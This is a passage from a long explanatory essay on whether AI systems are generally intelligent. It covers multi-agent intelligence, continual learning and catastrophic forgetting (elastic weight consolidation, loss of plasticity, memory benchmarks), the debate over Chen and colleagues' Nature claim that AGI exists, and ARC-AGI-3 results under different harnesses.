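Narrow AI could also lead to general AI indirectly, by making AI researchers more productive. It surely does make them more productive to some extent, but so do spreadsheets and faster chips. Almost any useful invention is a step toward general AI in this sense, so the claim is interesting only if the effect is large.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) reports that OpenAI increased the amount of text its models processed per researcher 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He sees this as a sign of steeply diminishing returns. The number of experiments is a crude measure, since a few well-chosen experiments can be worth more than many poor ones. The models were also language models, so the figures are not much evidence about narrow AI.

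If the current approach has a limit short of general AI, faster research will bring researchers to that limit sooner but not past it. They may then have more time to try other approaches, but general AI might come from one of those and not from improving present systems.

### General intelligence from many agents

General intelligence might also come from many systems working together. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". An agent here is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, usually with software tools. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. Bratton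 et al. attribute the intelligence of the whole largely to the rules and feedback that connect its parts, and say that a well-organised group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) had already compared such groups with human institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the accounting system as a whole could do things he could not. Evans and his co-authors also claim to find societies inside single models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning comes to resemble a debate among speakers with different views who question and correct one another. The researchers found that encouraging these debates made the models more accurate on hard problems. This is good evidence that debate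 helps reasoning, but a single person can also argue both sides of a question, so it doesn't show that intelligence has to be social.

Combining narrow systems can produce new abilities. For example, a program that transcribes speech, one that translates the transcript and one that reads the translation aloud together make an interpreter. Three programs chosen from ten can be connected in 720 different sequences (10 × 9 × 8), although most would be useless. Someone still has to recognise what a task requires and choose the right programs, which is Dreyfus's problem of relevance again.

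*Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025) uses coalitional skill games, a model from game theory, to study how to group AI systems. In the basic version, each agent has certain skills, each task requires certain skills, and a group can do a task if its members have all the required skills between them. A group can therefore do tasks that none of its members could do alone. This version assumes that the skills each task requires are already known, but in an unfamiliar situation, much of the difficulty lies in working them out.

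In many current systems, a language model divides up the work and other language models do most of it. These systems combine parts that are already fairly general into something more capable, so they are weak evidence that narrow systems can be combined into a general one. Human institutions are weak evidence for the same reason, since their members are already generally intelligent. Brains are a better precedent because no single neuron is generally intelligent. But evolution and learning organised those neurons over a very long time, which is different from combining finished programs for tasks such as chess and translation.

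Naam doubts that large numbers of agents add much intelligence. He argues that they mostly add speed and that the gains shrink quickly on harder problems, though he admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. Suppose each agent has an independent 10 percent chance of solving a problem, and a computer can check the answers. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, with ten agents and over 99 percent with 50. If no agent has any chance of solving the problem, adding more separate attempts will not help. Bratton and colleagues would point out that dividing the problem into parts might help, but only if somebody can find parts that the agents can manage.

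### Where Dreyfus and Mitchell were right

In 1965 Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and predicted how digital computers would do in each. His predictions help to separate his criticism of early AI from his view of what computers could ever do:

| Area | Some of Dreyfus's examples | His prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Computers can do it | They could already do it |
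| Informal activity | Riddles, translation that depends on context, recognising distorted patterns | Digital computers cannot do it | Neural networks now do all three |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Computers can do it | They play both perfectly or nearly so |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Computers can do only a little | They beat the best players and have proved famous theorems |

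Dreyfus was right that improving the programs of his day would not lead to general intelligence. Three decades of work on chess programs made them better at chess but gave them no understanding of ordinary language. He was also right to doubt that success in a formal area such as logic would carry over to informal ones. But he was wrong to claim that machines for informal tasks "could not be digital computers", since the neural networks that now do these tasks run on digital chips.

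Mitchell's criticism fits Deep Blue and Watson well. IBM tried to turn Watson into a medical adviser, but the results were disappointing, and it sold much of its health business in 2022. GPT-3 was her weakest example, because the same method, with more computation and further training, later produced systems with a much wider range of abilities. Her warning about shortcuts still applies to those systems. She also left open whether bigger networks and more data could provide the understanding she thought was missing.

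Most narrow systems have stayed narrow however good they became, so the record does not support Kurzweil's expectation as a general rule. It does support a more limited claim, that a general learning method produces systems that can do more kinds of things when it is given more computation and more varied data. Narrow projects outside this line of work contribute mainly when they produce a method that others can reuse, as translation research did with the transformer.

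The range of skills a language model can learn depends partly on what its training rewards. Training on text rewards skills that affect what people write, so it prepares a model much better for explaining how to ride a bicycle than for riding one. Developers can add images, video, practice at solving problems and data from robots, and each of these may broaden the model's skills further. A system could still learn many skills during training and be unable to keep learning from experience afterwards.

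## What continual learning is and whether general intelligence needs it

Continual learning is learning from a stream of new experience while keeping earlier abilities. People do it all the time. An accountant who learns a new tax code can still do long division. AI researchers often say continual learning is the main ability that current systems lack, but people use "continuous learning" to mean four different things, and widely used AI systems already do three of them.

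### Four things called continuous learning

Suppose a lawyer tells an AI assistant that her firm writes dates with the day first. The assistant could learn this in four ways. Its developer could train a new model that knows the firm's habits and replace the old one. The assistant's weights could change because of the conversation. It could follow the instruction for the rest of the conversation only because the instruction is in its input, which is called in-context learning. Or it could write the rule in a file and read it before each later conversation.

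| Kind of learning | What changes | Do widely used systems do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers release a better model | New weights replace the old ones | Yes |
| A deployed model learns from experience | Its weights, as people use it | Rarely, and mostly in specialised products |
| In-context learning | Only the material in the model's input | Yes |
| Outside memory | Notes or files that the model can read later | Yes, in many assistants and agents |

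According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, developers normally update a model by collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and then releasing it. The model does not learn while people are talking to it.

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, comes closer to changing a model's weights as people use it. It trains its coding model on users' reactions to it, and can produce a new version every five hours. For the smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next. One model trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. But each new version learns from many users at once, and its weights don't change while a programmer is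 using it.

Outside memory is much more common. ChatGPT can save facts about a user for later conversations, and coding agents summarise a long session when it no longer fits in the model's input. *When Memories Get Good* points out that in both cases the model writes compressed information for a later run of itself.

Some researchers use "continual learning" only for changes to a model's weights, while *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also includes changes to the software around a model whose weights stay fixed. The broader usage seems better for judging what a system can do, because the law firm's clients care only whether the dates are right.

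### Why neural networks forget

Developers could in principle let a model's weights change after every conversation. The main reason they don't is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities when trained on something new.

A network with a single weight, w, shows how this happens. Suppose its loss, or penalty for mistakes, on task A is (w − 1)². Training on A moves w to 1, where the loss is zero. Suppose the loss on task B is (w + 1)². Training on B then moves w down in small steps, perhaps to 0.6, then 0.28, then 0.02, until it reaches −1. The loss on B is now zero, but the loss on A has risen from 0 to (−1 − 1)², or 4. The training worked as intended, because the loss on B doesn't measure mistakes on A.

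One remedy is to penalise moving w away from its old value. With a penalty of (w − 1)², training on B minimises (w + 1)² + (w − 1)², which equals 2w² + 2 and is smallest at w = 0. The loss is then 1 on each task, so the network has forgotten less of A but also learned less of B. If the penalty is nine times as strong, w ends at 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 on A and 3.24 on B. No penalty can make the loss low on both tasks, because A needs w to be near 1 and B needs it to be near −1.

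Real networks have many weights, and some matter much less than others for a given task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used this fact in a method called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, it minimises

loss on B + sum, over every weight i, of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old value of wᵢ)²

λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one, and Fᵢ estimates how sharply performance on A depends on weight i. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most. In the one-weight example F is 2, so with λ = 1 the formula gives exactly the penalty (w − 1)².

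Suppose a network has two weights, u and v. The loss on A is (u − 1)², so v makes no difference to it, and the loss on B is (u + v + 1)². After learning A, the network has u = 1 and v = 0. Training on B then has the following results:

| Method | u | v | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

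Elastic weight consolidation changes only v, so the network can do both tasks perfectly. This works because many combinations of u and v solve task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks usually have more weights than they need, so a solution to the new task probably exists close to the solution to the old one.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task but left too little capacity for the second, while elastic weight consolidation let the network learn both. They also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games, where playing every game at human level or better earned the maximum total score of 10. With ordinary training, the total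 stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation it learned several, although it also had some weights reserved for each game and a separate record of recent play for each.

In a replication with digit images, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, 2025) also found much less forgetting, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

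A simpler approach is to mix old examples with new ones, but the store of old examples has to grow with the number of tasks. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, AI companies do this, and they also freeze a model's original weights and train small added layers. Training added layers works for small updates but not for larger skills, according to the article.

### Why neural networks stop learning

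A network that keeps training can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), which led to a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They gave a network 2,000 tasks in sequence, each of which was to tell apart two of 1,000 kinds of object, such as cats and buses.

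For each task, the researchers trained the network on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. They reset the final layer of weights before each task but kept the others. The network classified 89 percent of the test images correctly on an early task but only 77 percent by the 2,000th, about as well as a linear network, a much simpler kind that cannot build up features in layers. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because each test covered the task the network had just trained on.

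A network can lose plasticity when some of its units stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training changes its weights until that total is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and ordinary training can no longer adjust it.

Dohare and colleagues found the problem in many network designs. Some popular training techniques made it worse, while keeping the weights small reduced it considerably. They also proposed a method called continual backpropagation. Ordinary training starts by giving all the weights small random values, which give the network varied material to build on. Continual backpropagation keeps renewing this variety by giving new random weights to a small fraction of the least useful units after every example. In their experiments, the network appeared able to keep learning indefinitely.

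These networks were tiny by current standards, so the experiments don't show how fast a large language model would lose plasticity. The remedy, continual backpropagation, may not work everywhere. In a later test on a video game whose conditions keep changing, it brought little improvement over standard methods.

Remembering old tasks also conflicts with staying able to learn new ones, a problem researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. Elastic weight consolidation makes important weights harder to change, so each added task leaves fewer weights free to learn the next one. Continual backpropagation frees up units that seem useless, but some of them may be needed if an earlier task returns.

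### Learning at several speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. According to the paper, a standard language model adapts immediately to its input, but its stored knowledge stops changing when training ends.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and their colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a system called Hope, in which different groups of weights update at several speeds in between. The groups that change often as the model reads adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned, while those that change less often keep it for longer. When a fast group loses something, the model may be able to recover part of it from a slower one.

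They tested this by giving models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asking for translations into English. An ordinary model using in-context learning could use the material when it studied only one language. When it studied both in sequence, its scores dropped almost to what it could do from its original training alone. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory studied both languages in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's single-language scores. The ordinary model's scores dropped even though its weights never changed. In-context learning avoids catastrophic forgetting in the weights, but new material can still crowd out old material in the input.

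In another test, Behrouz and colleagues converted Meta's Llama models into this design and had them sort texts into a growing list of categories. The converted models did better than both elastic weight consolidation and in-context learning on all three collections of texts.

But changing weights was a poor substitute for looking back at the text. In one test, models trained from scratch by the researchers had to retrieve a particular item from several hidden in a long text. With 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a standard transformer scored 61.4 percent, a version of Hope that could not look back directly scored 14.8 percent, and a version that could scored 60.8 percent. These results make Hope a promising addition to current models, but learning over one long text is much easier than learning over a year of work.

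### Whether AI agents learn from experience

A strong system may do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculate

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

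If the maximum is 1 and a system averages 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, the gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25 percent. A system that does equally well with and without experience has a gain of zero, however capable it is.

In one of the six test areas, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries as it goes. Halfway through, some table names and column formats change, so the agent also has to notice which memories are out of date.

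These are some of the results, averaged over the six areas:

| What the system remembers with | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full record of earlier work in its input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which looks up the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| The full record of earlier work in its input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
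| The full record of earlier work in its input | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| A notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Plain in-context learning got the top score, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it beats specialised memory systems. But one such system, Mem0, did as well as the full record when both used the same model, and the margins of error are several percentage points wide.

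The systems often held on to early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong. They clearly learned to predict sales, but made almost no progress on a series of medical studies, where they seemed to follow misleading correlations. Experts had checked that the medical task was learnable.

The models date from spring 2026. Newer ones may learn more, but that isn't safe to assume, since Claude Opus 4.7 is more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and gained no more. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that change a model's weights, so the results show a weakness in current systems but don't show that changing the weights would fix it.

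How much a memory system seems to help also depends on how researchers choose the tasks. For *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which parts of earlier solutions were useful later, and compared them with sequences without that guarantee. On the planned sequences, memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new knowledge. On the others, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 connected tasks in each of five areas, working through the tasks in order usually helped, but how much varied widely by model and area.

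Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that agents with outside memory still face the stability–plasticity dilemma when they look things up. Writing a new note doesn't erase an old one, but only some notes fit in the model's input. Old and new experiences therefore compete for space, and a note that is never retrieved is as useless to the agent as a forgotten one.

### Whether the world is too big for a fixed model

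Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson* and is one of Dohare's co-authors, has founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only have approximate knowledge and has to keep updating it. Sutton thinks language models capture only about 25 percent of what intelligence involves. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and expects the cure to come from methods like continual backpropagation.

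*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent of any capacity is limited compared with its world because it is part of that world. Bigger models may therefore not solve the problem.

A limited memory is more useful if a forecaster can keep replacing what is in it. Suppose a quantity is 10 every day for half a year and 20 every day for the other half, and the forecaster can store only one number. The fixed forecast with the smallest maximum error is 15, which is wrong by 5 every day. A forecaster that stores yesterday's value and repeats it is wrong only on the day of the change.

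The big world hypothesis is hard to deny, but the forecasting example shows a gap in the argument from it. The better forecaster always follows the same rule, "repeat yesterday's value", and only the stored number changes. A language model with fixed weights and a file of notes works the same way. The size of the world therefore shows that something in the system has to keep changing, but not that the weights have to.

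*When Memories Get Good* argues that better notes and longer inputs will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough. Developers can also keep retraining their models to include new public knowledge. These methods are enough for many things people learn at work. For example, an agent that misreads a price can write "electronics prices are in cents" in a file and avoid repeating the mistake.

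Notes work less well for knowledge that is hard to put into words. Someone can read a book about wine and still not be able to tell two wines apart, and a long manual is a poor substitute for years of practice with a company's software. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of Engram propose training a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as a long-serving employee does. They sell this approach, but there is a good reason for it. A model that has absorbed a skill doesn't have to find the right note and work out how to apply it each time.

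Nobody has yet shown which approach is better for a broadly capable system over months of use. If the weights do have to change, whether this counts against the path claim depends on how developers change them. Behrouz and colleagues made some versions of Hope by converting existing Llama models, so success with that approach would be an improvement to the present kind of system. Sutton and Javed want agents that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from people, which would be a much bigger break from current methods.

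### Reasoning without new memories

In 1957 the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described a man, later identified as Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after an operation for epilepsy. When they tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, his age at the time of the operation. But his IQ score was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could still hold a conversation and solve problems, as long as he did not have to remember anything for long after his attention shifted.

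Molaison seems to have kept his general intelligence, so his case suggests that a system can reason about many subjects without forming new lasting memories. It doesn't show that general intelligence can develop without continual learning, since he had been learning for 27 years before the operation. A language model has also learned a great deal before its release, so the two cases are comparable in that respect.

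Molaison also kept some capacity for continual learning. Milner later asked him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days although he did not remember practising. In contrast, a deployed model with fixed weights and no notes retains nothing from one day to the next.

However, a model can hold far more in its input than a person can keep in mind, and it can read hundreds of pages of notes in seconds. A person with amnesia who relies on a notebook would need most of the day to read that much.

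Whether AGI requires continual learning depends largely on how long its tasks last. A machine could match people at any job that takes an afternoon without learning anything permanently, but to run a clinic for two years it would need some way to remember its patients and learn from its mistakes. Notes might be enough for much of this. Definitions of AGI also differ on whether continual learning is necessary. A system needs long-term memory storage to get a full score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it could show the skill-learning that Chollet emphasizes within a single long session.

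### Learning forever without becoming general

A basic spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail. If "prize" has appeared in 300 out of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 out of 1,000 wanted ones, its presence multiplies the odds that a new message is spam by 100. The filter updates its counts whenever the user marks a message as spam, so it keeps learning when spammers switch from prizes to parcels. It doesn't suffer from catastrophic forgetting, because updating the count for "parcel" doesn't change the count for "prize".

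However long the filter keeps learning like this, it will not be able to answer a letter, because it can learn only about words and can only attach one of two labels to a message. Continual learning is therefore not enough to make a system general.

More sophisticated systems can be just as narrow. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need maintenance. Over five years the models had to handle 25 product configurations, and storing all the old sensor data for retraining would often have been impractical. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. Despite this large practical benefit, the models still only predict maintenance.

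A continual learner can become general only if it meets a wide variety of situations, can act in many ways, and gets useful feedback on what it does. Language models already get much of that variety from their initial training, so continual learning would probably add more to them than it adds to a spam filter.

Continual learning might also make models more specialised. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that continual learning gets harder as models become more general, so models that learn continually will be specialists. Baseten sells services for running AI models and would benefit from a market with many specialised ones, but its argument fits how forgetting works. In the example with two weights, the network could learn task B without getting worse at task A because task A didn't use v. A model with thousands of abilities has fewer unused weights.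 People also specialise as they gain experience, and a surgeon may forget most of the chemistry she learned at school. But she could relearn it or take up carpentry, and a specialised model would need to keep that ability to count as general in the way people are.

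## Whether the AI of 2026 is generally intelligent

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence already exists. All four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They wrote before the most impressive AI results of 2026, some of which bear directly on their critics' objections.

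### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth, meaning ability in areas as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They compare a system with one person, not humanity as a whole. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they do not require a system to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or surpass people.

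They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think the leading language models had reached the lower two levels by early 2026.

The argument then relies on judging machines and people by the same standard. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, because intelligence best explains so much good performance. Chen and colleagues say we should draw the same inference about language models, which show more ability than we usually demand of a person.

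Some of the evidence that current AI is generally intelligent is weak. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. But Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a much simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed by exploiting its judges' gullibility. The expert-level results are harder to explain this way, because fooling a judge does not help a model solve an olympiad problem.

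Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that high test scores don't establish this. They are right about the tests, but their historical argument is weaker than they think. One of the original standards they cite is Legg and Hutter's definition, which is based entirely on behaviour, the kind of definition they criticise.

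The philosopher's blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use for something more demanding than the breadth and competence of one person. It concludes that the question they ask is a bigger problem.

### Bodies and goals

Some critics say that nothing without a body can be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues call this a bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would consider an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his ability to move.

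In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story replied that Chen and colleagues had themselves defined general intelligence by what humans can do, so they can hardly call it a bias to include controlling a body. Will Conner, also a philosopher, added that Hawking did have a body, and that people usually care about bodies because an intelligent system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it.

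Story has found an inconsistency, though Chen and colleagues could remove it by saying they mean only intellectual tasks. Conner's point is about an ability, so experiments can test it. A system might get its feedback from software instead of arms and legs.

On agency, Chen and colleagues admit that language models do not set their own goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They say such a system would still be intelligent. Conner thinks they reach this conclusion too quickly. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively.

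The Oracle example seems right if intelligence means answering questions. It is less convincing as an example of doing "almost all cognitive tasks", because deciding what to do next is itself a cognitive task. A manager who gave excellent answers but never noticed a problem without being asked would be bad at the job.

### Real intelligence or a good imitation

Other critics deny that good performance shows understanding. Chen and colleagues reply that having a model of the world requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, such as if a glass fell on a pillow instead of a stone floor. Searle would say that his Chinese Room could do this too.

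The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that their definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He also objects that it lists mathematics and language, which are results of intelligence, instead of saying what intelligence is. His third objection is that it is too broad, like defining gold as a yellowish metal. A miner could not use that definition to prove he had found gold, because pyrite would also fit. Feser takes intelligence to be the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

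The gold example shows that a definition based on performance can't settle whether there is more to intelligence than performance. But Chen and colleagues think intelligence is a functional property, which different materials can have, and being gold is not such a property. Eryk Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press, also traces their claim to functionalism, so the disagreement is largely the old dispute over whether functionalism is true.

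Feser thinks we already know that AI only imitates intelligence, because its methods respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares this to knowing that the stage magicians Penn and Teller are not doing real magic, however good the trick, because they use sleight of hand. He therefore rejects the idea that intelligence and imitation are rival explanations of the same evidence.

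In comparing AI to stage magic, he assumes what he needs to prove. Stage magic isn't real magic because real magic, by definition, doesn't use ordinary physical means. Intelligence isn't defined that way, and brains apparently produce it by physical means, or at least with their help. A stage magician also only appears to cut someone in half, whereas a computer that produces a valid proof has actually proved the theorem.

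In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to Chen and colleagues' comparison between people and machines. He says they treat both as "black boxes" that we can judge only by their outputs, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how people produce intelligent behaviour, so we have no alternative to calling them intelligent. Engineers do know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without any intelligence. He argues that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

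No machine could meet that standard, because a machine's workings always account for its behaviour. People might not meet it either once neuroscientists had explained the brain, yet we would not conclude that nobody was intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also leaves most of its behaviour unexplained. Researchers had to run experiments to discover how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, for example. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

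The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument from the same difference, also on Daily Nous. A shopper can reasonably judge at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit. When a person answers well, part of our evidence that they are intelligent is that they have a human brain and went to school. We lack that evidence about a language model, so the same answers support a weaker conclusion. Block's lookup table shows that good answers alone cannot establish intelligence.

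Maudlin seems right that using this background knowledge isn't a bias. This means we need evidence about how models reach their answers, but it doesn't show that the models are unintelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models kept giving confident ratings. People and models were apparently judging in different ways, and the difference showed in their behaviour once researchers looked at more than the final ratings.

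### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

The best later evidence about unfamiliar situations comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test. It consists of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore to find out what each action does, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games use only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and simple geometry, so a player can't succeed by knowing facts.

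ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the foundation set a human standard for the test. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for puzzle skill. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People could solve every game. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes, because a system that tries everything until something works has not learned much.

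When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, as The Decoder reported. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in its best run. In a run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

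The way Astra played is relevant to Maudlin's request for evidence about how answers arise. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meant lengthening one coloured mechanism and then shortening another. In a version of the test that let it write programs, it played a maze game with guards by writing a program to find paths, then adding rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols moved. It also checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

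Astra adapted to feedback and worked out goals that nobody had told it, which answers part of Conner's objection. This doesn't look like a lookup table or a conversational trick. But working out the goal of a game is different from deciding what is worth doing, and a person still had to start the game.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models and one of Quattrociocchi's co-authors, had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the notes "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that people outside OpenAI know too little about how the system works.

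The count of actions is also limited because it measures how much experience a system needs in a new game, but not how much it learned beforehand. Chollet's formula divides by both. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have an advantage over a member of the public, and the count would not reflect it. Efficiency can also be measured in money. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

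Systems from outside the richest laboratories can also do well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a freely available language model on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a related competition. The agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions, then noted which they had confirmed and which they had ruled out. The system learned through these notes without training its weights on the test games, and this was enough for games that last a few hours at most.

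### Why one model has two scores

The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it, called the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other kind, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

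| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports most of the November figures, including the first perfect score, by GPT-6.2 Astra.

A person playing with the standard harness would forget their train of thought after each move and have only a page of notes to go by. OpenAI discovered how much this matters in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and condensed histories. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level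 on the official test.

Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which made the improvement over two months look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its extra reasoning was switched off, 34 points more than its best score with the standard harness.

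TNW's headline overstates the software's contribution, because the adapter contains no solutions to the games and can only preserve what the model has worked out. The standard harness score is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter score better shows what a working system can do, since people also play with their memories intact.

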